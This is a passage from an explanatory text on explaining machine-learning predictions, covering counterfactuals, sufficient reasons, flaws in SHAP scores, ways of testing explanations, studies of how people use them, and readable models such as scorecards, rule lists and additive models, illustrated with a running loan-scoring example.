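where *x* is the original case and the sum runs over the features. The first term draws the prediction towards the target, and the program raises λ until the prediction is close enough. The second term keeps the changes small. It divides each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the typical distance of people's values from the median, and it tends to alter a few features instead of slightly changing all of them.

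"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" explains a prediction by finding the smallest change to a person's data that would have led to a different prediction. The paper tests this method on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades. For one student, the explanation was that the model would have predicted an average grade if the student's admission test score had been 34. For some black students, the smallest change included a change of race, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race.

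The measure of distance affects the advice. Suppose a refused applicant would get the loan with either £5,000 more income or £2,000 more in savings, and the typical deviation is £10,000 for income and £1,000 for savings. Dividing each change by its typical deviation gives distances of 0.5 and 2, so the method suggests a higher income. If it measured both changes in pounds, it would suggest saving more. Neither measure reflects which change this applicant would find easier.

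Later methods try to give advice that people can use. In 2019 Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu published a method that lets users mark features that cannot change, such as age. It then uses integer programming to find the easiest change to the other features that would alter the decision, or to prove that no such change exists. In 2020 Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues generated several different counterfactuals for each person to choose from.

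Ben's only option is to gain both a high income and savings. But if the formula contains the extra term, a program that does not account for the match between income and postcode will find what looks like a smaller change. A high income in the poorer district scores 150, so the program will report that Ben needs only a higher income. If he got one and moved to the richer district, where every high earner in the data lives, he would score 50 and the lender would refuse him again.

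Even correct advice can become outdated. If the lender raises its cut-off from 60 to 85 while Ben is saving, his new score of 80 will no longer be enough. A counterfactual is only guaranteed to hold for the model and cut-off in use when it was produced, so a lender that presents it as advice may appear to be promising to approve a later application.

### How the two kinds of reason fit together

Sufficient reasons and minimal changes describe the same facts in two ways. The table lists both for each kind of applicant under the original formula.

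| Applicant | Sufficient reasons for the decision | Minimal changes that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | High income and savings together | Lose income, or lose savings |
| High income, no savings | No savings | Gain savings |
| Low income, savings | Low income | Gain income |
| Ben | Low income, or no savings | Gain both income and savings |

Ana has the loan for one reason with two parts, and she would lose it if either part no longer held. Ben was refused for two separate reasons, each sufficient alone, so he would get the loan only if neither applied.

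This pattern holds for any model. A change that reverses a decision must alter at least one feature in every sufficient reason, because any reason left intact would still guarantee the old decision. In 2020 Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets of features that overlap with every minimal reversing change, and vice versa. A program that has found all of one kind can therefore compute the other without running the model again.

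The changes in this result are sets of features, regardless of how far each value has to move, so with numerical columns they can differ from Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals. For example, a very large rise in income might reverse a refusal by itself, so that income alone counts as a minimal set, while the nearest counterfactual combines a modest rise in income with slightly more savings.

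A loan officer can justify a refusal by giving Ben a sufficient reason, and Ben can check whether the facts in it are true. If he wants to know what to do next, he needs to know what change would get the loan approved. A lender could serve both purposes in one sentence by giving him both of his sufficient reasons and saying that each was enough for a refusal.

### When SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature first

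Sufficient reasons also provide a test of feature attributions. Xuanxiang Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it appears in at least one sufficient reason, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

A different scoring formula shows how an irrelevant feature can get a higher Shapley value than a relevant one:

score = 20 + 30·*I* + 40·*S* − 40·*I*·*S*

Everyone with a high income scores 50, with or without savings. People with a low income score 60 if they have savings and 20 if they do not. Ana's high income is a sufficient reason for her score of 50, so savings are irrelevant to it.

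The average score is 45. Someone who knows only that Ana has a high income expects 50, and someone who knows only that she has savings expects (50 + 60) / 2 = 55. If income comes first, it gets 5 points and savings get 0. If savings come first, they get 10 points and income gets −5. On average, income gets 0 and savings get 5. Savings therefore get all the credit, although Ana's high income fixed her score at 50 whether or not she had savings. Income and savings are independent here, so the interventional and conditional rules for filling in unknown values agree, and switching between them would not help.

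Huang and Marques-Silva found the same problem in ordinary models. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant to the prediction. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they counted the cases in which an irrelevant feature scored higher than a relevant one, and found some with both exact Shapley values and the SHAP program's estimates. The problem was less serious in one data set, where all but one of the features were relevant and the irrelevant one scored lower than several of the others.

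*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives proofs for broader groups of models, which answers the possible objection that such examples are artificial, particularly those that treat class labels as numbers. For any even number of features from four upwards, there is a yes/no model and a case in which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score and a relevant one gets zero. The same problems occur in models that predict a quantity, even if their output changes only gradually with their inputs. The proofs show that such models exist, but not how common they are in practice.

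A defender of Shapley values can also reply that they have a different purpose, which is to explain why Ana's score differs from the average. Before anyone knows her income, learning that she has savings does raise the expected score from 45 to 55. Janzing and colleagues made this argument against an earlier complaint. It is mathematically sound, but it does not help a lender that has to give Ana reasons for the score she received. If the lender listed the features with the largest shares, it would name her savings and leave out her income.

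Marques-Silva and his co-authors now blame the value function, not the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that other researchers' replacements for Shapley values can also be unsatisfactory, and that it is better to keep the formula and change the value function. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews the resulting *corrected SHAP scores* and ways to compute them efficiently. One version of the value function assigns 1 to a set of known features that guarantees the prediction and 0 to any other set. Adding an irrelevant feature to a set never makes it guarantee the prediction if it didn't already, so an irrelevant feature always scores zero. With this value function, Ana's income correctly gets 1 and her savings get 0.

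But corrected scores still leave out part of the reason. Under the original loan formula, Ana's income and savings get 1/2 each because she needs both for approval. Ben's also get 1/2 each, because either one is enough to refuse him and each comes first in half the orders. Their scores are the same, but Ana could lose her loan if either one changed, while Ben would need to change both to get his. Regulators who want reasons people can act on would do better to ask for sufficient reasons than for scores.

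### Changing an input and changing a life

All these methods change the values in the model's input fields, but people have to change their circumstances, and one change often causes others. In 2021 Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera illustrated this with a bank that approves a loan if a person's salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The counterfactual explanations are that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000.

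Suppose, though, that people save 30 cents of each extra dollar they earn. A $10,000 raise would then bring savings up to $28,000, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is exactly $225,000. The person therefore needs a raise of $10,000, not the $25,000 given in the explanation. To work this out, the bank would have to know how salary affects savings, which it can't learn from the model or a table of past customers without further assumptions.

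A change can also reverse the model's decision without improving anything else. If the lender used postcode in place of income, a refused applicant with savings could get a loan by renting a room in the richer district. The counterfactual would be correct, but moving would not make the applicant more able to repay. If many people followed the advice, postcode would stop predicting repayment, and the lender would have to retrain its model and change the reasons it gives applicants.

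The pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk, so a patient without asthma could be told that having it would have lowered their predicted risk of death. That is true of the model, but the patients with asthma did better because they received extra treatment.

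## Testing an explanation, against the model and with people

Two programs can give different but reasonable-looking explanations of Ana's score. Researchers check explanations against the model by changing its inputs, or by building models for which they already know the right explanation. They also test whether explanations help people understand the model or make better decisions. An explanation that does well when checked against the model may still not help people.

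### Deletion and insertion curves

If an explanation ranks the features correctly, removing the top ones should change the prediction quickly. A *deletion test* checks this for one case:

1. Rank the features by the size of their attributions.
2. Replace the value of the top feature, so that the model no longer has the real one, and record the output.
3. Do the same with the next feature, and continue until no real values are left.
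4. Plot the output against the number of features removed, and measure the area under the curve.

For a high score like Ana's, a small area means that the output fell early, as it should. An *insertion test* starts with no real values and adds them in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, whose study of fraud detection supplied the eight versions of Shapley values described earlier, track the model's uncertainty instead of its score:

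1 − (1/*d*) Σ [*H*(*k*) − *H*(0)] / [*H*(*d*) − *H*(0)]

Here *d* is the number of features, *k* runs from 1 to *d*, and *H*(*k*) is the *entropy* of the prediction after removing the top *k* features. With two possible outcomes, entropy is highest when the model gives each a 50% chance. A result near 0 means the model became uncertain almost at once.

The result depends on what replaces the missing values. Ana's interventional Shapley values rank income first, savings second and postcode third. Her conditional Shapley values tie income and postcode for first and put savings last. The table shows her score after each removal, starting from 80, under both ways of filling in the missing values.

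| Order of removal | Interventional filling | Average | Conditional filling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, postcode | 45, 37.5, 37.5 | 40 | 80, 65, 37.5 | 60.8 |
| Income, postcode, savings | 45, 45, 37.5 | 42.5 | 80, 45, 37.5 | 54.2 |

A lower average is better, so each ranking wins the test that uses its own filling rule. Comparing two explanations this way may therefore show only which one shares the test's assumptions. The test also uses only the order of the attributions, not their sizes, so shares of 31.25, 11.25 and 0 get the same result as shares of 3, 2 and 1.

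In 2018 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model without the top-ranked features, which avoids querying it on impossible rows. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model. They may therefore be unable to retrain it. Retraining also tests a different model from the one in use, as it does when used to rank features by importance.

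### Stability, sparsity and known answers

Stability tests change a case slightly and compare the explanations before and after. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide the size of the change in the attributions by the size of the change in the output, adding a small constant to the divisor to prevent division by zero. A low result means a stable explanation. But a program that gave every applicant the same explanation would score 0, the best possible result. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a simpler example, an explanation that repeats the prediction, which is true and depends on the model but teaches people nothing.

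Sometimes an explanation should change sharply between two almost identical cases. Suppose a lender approves loans below £5,000 and above £15,000 but refuses those in between. The nearest approved amount is lower for someone who asked for £9,900 but higher for someone who asked for £10,100. An explanation based on the nearest approval would therefore have to point the two applicants in opposite directions.

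*Sparsity* is how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. A common measure divides the sum of the absolute attributions by the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if one feature gets all the attribution and √3, about 1.73, if three features get equal shares. Ana's interventional shares give 1.28 and her conditional ones 1.73. The interventional explanation is easier to take in, but the measure does not show whether the attribution goes to the right features.

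Researchers can check that directly on simulated data, as in the experiments on permutation importance. However, the known answer describes the simulation, and the trained model may work differently. If researchers generate outcomes from income but the trained model uses postcode, an explanation that names postcode describes the model correctly even though it doesn't match the simulation. Writing the model by hand avoids this ambiguity, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* uses small handwritten models. For models that predict a quantity, it counts two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. It then looks for features that determine the output to within that tolerance but get a SHAP score of 0.

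An explanation method can be checked against a known answer only on a model simple enough for people to know that answer. One failure on such a model disproves a general guarantee, but a pass doesn't show that the method works on complex models. Günther and colleagues note that the existing guarantees for SHAP and LIME cover simple cases such as linear models, while people most need explanations of complex ones. Researchers have also built models whose bias LIME and SHAP did not reveal.

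### When methods disagree

An analyst who does not know the right answer might run several methods and trust whatever they agree on. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen methods disagree. Most counted methods as disagreeing if their top features differed (21 people), if they gave a feature opposite signs (19) or if they put the top features in a different order (18). All but one thought the numbers themselves were not comparable between methods.

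The researchers turned these answers into six measures:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common.
- *Rank agreement* counts only shared features in the same position.
- *Sign agreement* counts only shared features with the same sign.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign.
- *Rank correlation* compares the order of a whole set of features.
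- *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on *gradients*, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. One of the data sets, COMPAS, has seven features for 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether each defendant was at high risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in closer to opposite orders than to the same order. Disagreement was generally stronger on a data set of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

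Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of the seven COMPAS features. Any two sets of five must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 60%. Two random rankings would have, on average, 71% feature agreement but only 14% rank agreement. It is therefore unsurprising that the methods agreed more on which features were important than on their positions.

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. For a linear model, the gradient with respect to a feature is the feature's weight, while gradient × input multiplies that weight by the feature's value. A feature with a large weight and a value of zero therefore ranks near the top by the first method and last by the second. These two methods consistently disagreed in the experiments. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which explanation is correct usually has no answer, because it amounts to asking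 which mathematical conditions the user prefers.

In a second study, 25 people (13 from universities and 12 from industry) each compared five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed, though the researchers had picked the pairs to show various levels of agreement. When people saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when debugging, because a correct explanation of a badly flawed model will look wrong.

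Fourteen of the participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way of resolving them. The other two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, is therefore based on 12 of 14 people.

Agreement between methods does not prove that their explanations are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them. A developer who does this controls how much the methods disagree, so their agreement is no longer independent evidence for the explanations. Methods can also agree because they share a weakness. With the extra term 100·*I*·(1 − *P*) in the loan formula, LIME and interventional Shapley values both give living in the richer district a negative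 effect on Ana's score, although the term affects no real applicant.

The same method can also rank features differently after the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that when features are strongly related, no ranking based on a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the loan example, one training run might produce a model that uses income, and the next a model that uses postcode. A ranking that is faithful to each model changes between runs, so it is not stable. A ranking that always puts income first is stable but wrong about some of the models, and one that declares a tie is incomplete because it does not rank the two features.

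The size of the problem depends on the type of model. For boosted trees, the preprint derives that the dominant feature is overweighted by a factor of 1/(1 − αρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features and α is the share of the signal that each tree captures. With ρ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the factor is about 1.7. For random forests, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

### An impossibility theorem

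*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, concerns what people can infer from an attribution even if the program computes it perfectly. The theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom (the attributions add up to the whole gap), and linearity corresponds to additivity, so SHAP meets both conditions. *Integrated gradients*, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference case to the actual one, also meets them.

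The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, which neural networks easily provide. Under these conditions, using an attribution to infer how the model behaves can be no better than random guessing.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a score depends only on income, which has five equally common levels.

| Income level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
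| Model A | 10 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Model B | 20 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

An applicant at income level 3 scores 60 under both models, 20 points above average. Income is the only feature, so by completeness its attribution must be +20 in both. Yet moving up one level would add 10 points under model A and subtract 10 under model B. Anyone who sees only the +20 has to predict the same direction for both models, and will be wrong about one of them.

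The same trick works on models with many features. Model B is model A plus a curve with the values 10, 10, 0, −20 and 0 at income levels 1 to 5. The curve is zero at level 3 and averages zero over all levels, so its expected contribution for an applicant at level 3 is zero whether or not the analyst knows the applicant's income. Because Shapley values are additive, adding the curve to any model leaves all of that applicant's interventional Shapley values unchanged, but it lowers the effect of moving up one level by 20 points.

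The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. If an above-average income contributes +20 to a linear model's score, a higher income must raise the score further. The theorem also doesn't apply to gradients for tiny changes, since a gradient measures the slope at the point itself, though it may not predict the effect of a larger change. The most direct way around the theorem is to run the model again at level 4, which gives 70 or 50 and answers the applicant's question without any attribution.

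Bilodeau and colleagues published the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. The most obvious objection is that the theorem describes the worst case. It proves that misleading pairs of models exist, but not that training often produces them. The paper's experiments used small neural networks, so they do not show how common the problem is in boosted trees.

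A lender could also rule out both curves in the example by training a model whose score never falls as income rises. But then everyone would know, before seeing any attribution, that a higher income could not hurt. A better reply is that the example uses only one explanation. Someone could tell the two models apart by comparing the attributions of applicants at levels 3 and 4, at least if income does not interact with other features, though querying the model at level 4 is simpler.

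The theorem is consistent with Janzing and colleagues' defence of SHAP as an explanation of the gap between a prediction and the average prediction. But it means that a lender should test any advice based on a positive attribution on the model before giving it.

### How much an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask more broadly whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Suppose an outsider knows only that the lender uses a decision tree. Ana's score rules out the trees that give her a different score, and her explanation rules out some more. Günther and colleagues call an explanation *informative* if the set of models left after it is less complex than the set before it.

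They measure the complexity of a set by how well its members can fit random labels, a quantity known as *Rademacher complexity*:

average of max over *f* of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ)

Here the *n* cases *x*ᵢ are random, each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and *f* can be any model in the set. If almost any pattern of labels can be fitted by some model in the set, the average is high, and the outsider learns little from knowing that the lender's model belongs to the set.

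For a linear model, a gradient is highly informative because the score and gradient at one point determine the whole formula. If the model may also have tiny but steep ripples, the gradient is no longer informative because it reflects only the ripple at that point. Gradients are also useless for decision trees, whose output is flat except where it jumps. SHAP explanations and anchors are uninformative about decision trees in general, but informative if the outsider knows that the tree has only a few levels. The same explanation can therefore be more informative to someone who knows more about the model.

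This standard is demanding because it concerns what an outsider can deduce about the model as a whole, while Ben may only want to know about his own refusal. An engineer who can run the model on new cases also doesn't have to rely on a single explanation. But the result matters for applicants and regulators, who often can't query the model themselves. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable the model is, or give explanations they can confirm for a whole region around the case. They find it hard to imagine such methods being appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act without these additions.

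### Predicting apartment prices

None of these tests measures what people do with an explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 participants online and randomly divided them into five groups of about 250. Two groups saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two saw a model with eight. In each pair, one group saw the model's weights and the other saw a black box. The fifth group had no model. All participants saw the same apartments, and both models gave the same rounded predictions, so any differences between the four model groups came from how the researchers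 presented the model.

After practising on ten apartments, people judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, then saw it and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions any more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, although the model was more accurate than they were and following it would have helped. People who saw the weights were also less likely to correct the two bad predictions. The second experiment used lower prices, typical of the United States as a whole, and gave similar results.

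The researchers suspected information overload. In an analysis they had not planned, the group that saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices. This suggests that even a linear model can be too much to read while making another decision.

Participants in these experiments were not experts, but professionals also misread explanations. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about their use of SHAP plots and a readable type of additive model. They found that the data scientists often trusted the tools too much and that few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Krishna and colleagues summarise the study as showing that data scientists could not use the tools effectively to debug models.

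### The fraud-review study

The most detailed test of Shapley values with people is a 2026 study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues. Its main finding was that the explanations did not improve decisions. Five of the seven researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and the other two are at the University of Porto. Feedzai has a commercial interest in explanations, but the main finding goes against that interest.

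Thirty-seven people completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets. One contained real card payments from Feedzai, with 54 features. The others covered health risks in pregnancy, German loans, home-equity credit and income. The predictions came from logistic regressions and boosted trees. For each case, people saw a risk score, the raw data and usually an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". People decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

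Each person saw different versions of Shapley values without knowing which was which. For comparison, some cases had no explanation. The researchers allowed for differences between people, between data sets and in the difficulty of cases. They reported the effects as *odds ratios*. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. If half of all decisions were right without an explanation, a ratio of 1.58 would mean that 61% were right with one.

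The table lists the versions by how they fill in unknown features. It compares accuracy and confidence with those for reviews that had no explanation, and clarity with that of the average explanation.

| Unknown features come from | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Column means | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform draws from each range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
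| Real rows | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Real values, each column separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional draws | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Real cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably changed accuracy. Explanations didn't save time either, and with the zero reference the median review took 16% longer. But conditional draws, generated counterfactuals and column means clearly raised people's confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, because confidence rose without a reliable change in accuracy. A more direct test would compare how often people followed wrong scores with and without an explanation.

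The versions that raised people's confidence most were also the least accurately computed. To make all eight fast enough, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values, then compared the results with careful KernelSHAP estimates. The top feature matched in 90% of cases for the zero reference, but in only 63% for conditional draws and 53% for generated counterfactuals. In those last two versions, the top feature was often wrong even by the method's own definition.

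The standard tests against the model did not predict what people thought of an explanation. The zero reference had the best deletion score (0.11) but was the most confusing version. The version that used real cases with a chosen range of outputs had the best insertion score (0.95) and the sparsest explanations, but people also found it confusing. The clearest version tied for the worst insertion score. When the researchers compared individual cases, none of the tests was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. However, the chart always showed four features, so people could not see the full difference between a sparse explanation and a long one.

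The study was too small to rule out a useful effect on accuracy. The version with the highest ratio scored 1.19, but given the standard error, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, they would be right between 66% and 80% of the time with one. Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, and they were faster than the others but not noticeably more accurate.

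Most participants also reported no knowledge of the field (between 62% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the data set). To improve on a model, a person has to notice when it is wrong. An attribution can show that a payment's size raised the risk score, but only someone who knows how customers usually spend can judge whether it should have. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much explanations help experienced analysts with cases they know well.

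### Tasks where explanations helped

Explanations have helped people when their task was to judge or describe the model. In the LIME experiments, people got better at picking the sounder of two text classifiers and at noticing that a model relied on snow, which required only common knowledge.

In 2011 Johan Huysmans and colleagues tested four ways of presenting a model: decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, and rules whose conditions combine several features. People used each format to answer questions about the model's decisions. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, and most preferred them. Confidence and accuracy rose together here, unlike in the fraud study. People could answer every question from the model alone, without knowing anything it did not capture.

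Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found ways to help people who could see a model's weights notice its mistakes. In their third experiment, participants estimated each price both before and after they saw the model. Those who saw the weights corrected the bad predictions better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, the researchers added a note to some people's screens saying that an apartment was unusual. People who saw the weights were again less likely to correct the model without the note, but with it they did about as well as people who saw a black box.

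## Training a readable model instead

A lender can avoid many of these problems by scoring applicants with a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for doing so. Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University, and a journal published the final version in 2019. Her argument has four steps:

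1. An explanation that always matched a black box could replace it.
2. An explanation that does not always match will sometimes mislead people.
3. On tables whose columns have clear meanings, a readable model is often as accurate as a black box.
4. People should therefore use readable models for decisions with serious consequences, such as bail, medical treatment and loans.

### Whether explanations have to be wrong

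A lender could replace a forest with a short tree that gave the same answer on every input. But an explanation of one decision can be exact without reproducing the model, as with Ben's sufficient reason, "no savings". Rudin herself describes a similar case, in which a lender refuses anyone who meets any of several hundred conditions. The full list is too long for anyone to take in, but a refused applicant needs to see only the condition she met.

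The second step is hard to dispute for explanations that only approximate the model. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person cannot tell. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while using different columns, as the postcode copy did. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found an effect of race after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so the linear model could have used race to compensate for curved relationships it could not represent.

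An imperfect explanation can still expose a flaw. Rudin accepts that a post hoc explanation would have revealed that a network for reading X-rays relied on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Her objection is therefore stronger when a lender gives Ben an approximate explanation as the reason for refusing him a loan than when an engineer uses one as a lead to check.

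### Scorecards and rule lists

A *scorecard* is a linear model with few features and whole-number weights, so a person can add up the points by hand. Rudin shows one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It gives up to two points for the number of earlier arrests, one for an earlier arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and it subtracts one for being 40 or over.

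| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests scores 2, and a 45-year-old with the same record scores 0. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

RiskSLIM, the program that produced this scorecard, looks for the points that minimise

average of log(1 + exp(−*y* × score)) + λ × (number of features used)

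where *y* is 1 for people who were arrested and −1 for the others, and every weight is a whole number from −10 to 10. The first term is the usual measure of error in logistic regression. The second makes each extra feature pay for itself. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is quicker, but according to Rudin it tends to give less accurate scorecards. Ten features allow 21¹⁰ scorecards, or about 17 trillion, so the program cannot try them all. It searches with a simpler approximation of the error, which it refines as it goes, and with a moderate number of features it finds the best scorecard, or one close to it, within minutes.

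A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules in which the first one that applies gives the answer. CORELS, another program from Rudin's group, minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. The program can prove that no other list does better. In the loan example, the list "if high income and savings, approve; otherwise refuse" makes no mistakes and has one rule, so its total is 0.01. With no rules, the best the lender can do is refuse everyone, for a total of 0.25. Every other list has at least one rule, so its total can't be below 0.01. CORELS uses limits of this kind to discard huge numbers of lists without examining them. More than one list can have the lowest total, and here a list that tests postcode instead of income ties with the first.

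CORELS found a list of three rules in less than a minute on records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs over 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistyped 1% of entries at random, about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that a rule list can match boosted trees. Rudin's evidence for that comes from other studies of reoffending, in which readable models and standard machine learning did about equally well.

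Searches for provably best models are becoming practical for larger tables. For linear regressions that can use only a limited number of features, Vidal and Ferry report that methods from 2016 could handle hundreds to a few thousand candidate features. A 2026 program that runs on graphics processors can handle up to 100,000.

### Additive models

Scorecards and linear models cannot follow a curve unless someone first divides a feature into ranges. The risk of reoffending, for example, falls with age and then levels off. A *generalised additive model* (GAM) gives each feature a curve of its own and adds up the results:

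prediction = constant + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

For yes/no outcomes, the model converts the sum to a probability in the same way as logistic regression. People read the model as a set of plots, one for each feature. These look like partial dependence plots, but they lose no information through averaging, because the curves together are the whole model.

The best additive model for the loan example is 2.5 + 55·*I* + 15·*S*, the same line that LIME fits when it weights all copies equally. It explains 93.5% of the variance in the scores and gets all four decisions right. One more term makes it exact, by adding 7.5 points when income and savings are both high or both low and subtracting 7.5 when they differ.

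Models with such pair terms are called GA²Ms. The training program first fits the best additive model, then ranks all pairs of features by how well they explain the remaining errors, and keeps as many pairs as improve predictions on held-out cases. A person can read each pair term as a heat map. The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), from Microsoft Research, learns the curves by boosting small trees. Each tree tests a single feature, so the trees for one feature add up to one curve. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that an EBM also explains single predictions exactly. For Ana, it would list the effect of having both income and savings as a separate item, as an interaction index does.

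### The pneumonia model

The model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients might die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one data set a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The *AUC* is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.

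A less accurate program that learned rules from the same data found the asthma pattern. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana reports that the team asked doctors about the rule. The doctors thought it was probably real, because hospitals admitted patients with asthma at once. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

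The team could have repaired the neural network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma column. They rejected the network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed, such as a low risk for pregnant women who had also received extra care. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

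Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on 14,199 patients from the project, each described by 46 features. They also trained additive models on a much larger set of records to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| AUC | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
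| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The pneumonia GA²M had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and ten for pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve looked odd because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, the code for a normal or missing measurement. A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph without changing the rest of the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model correct for insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

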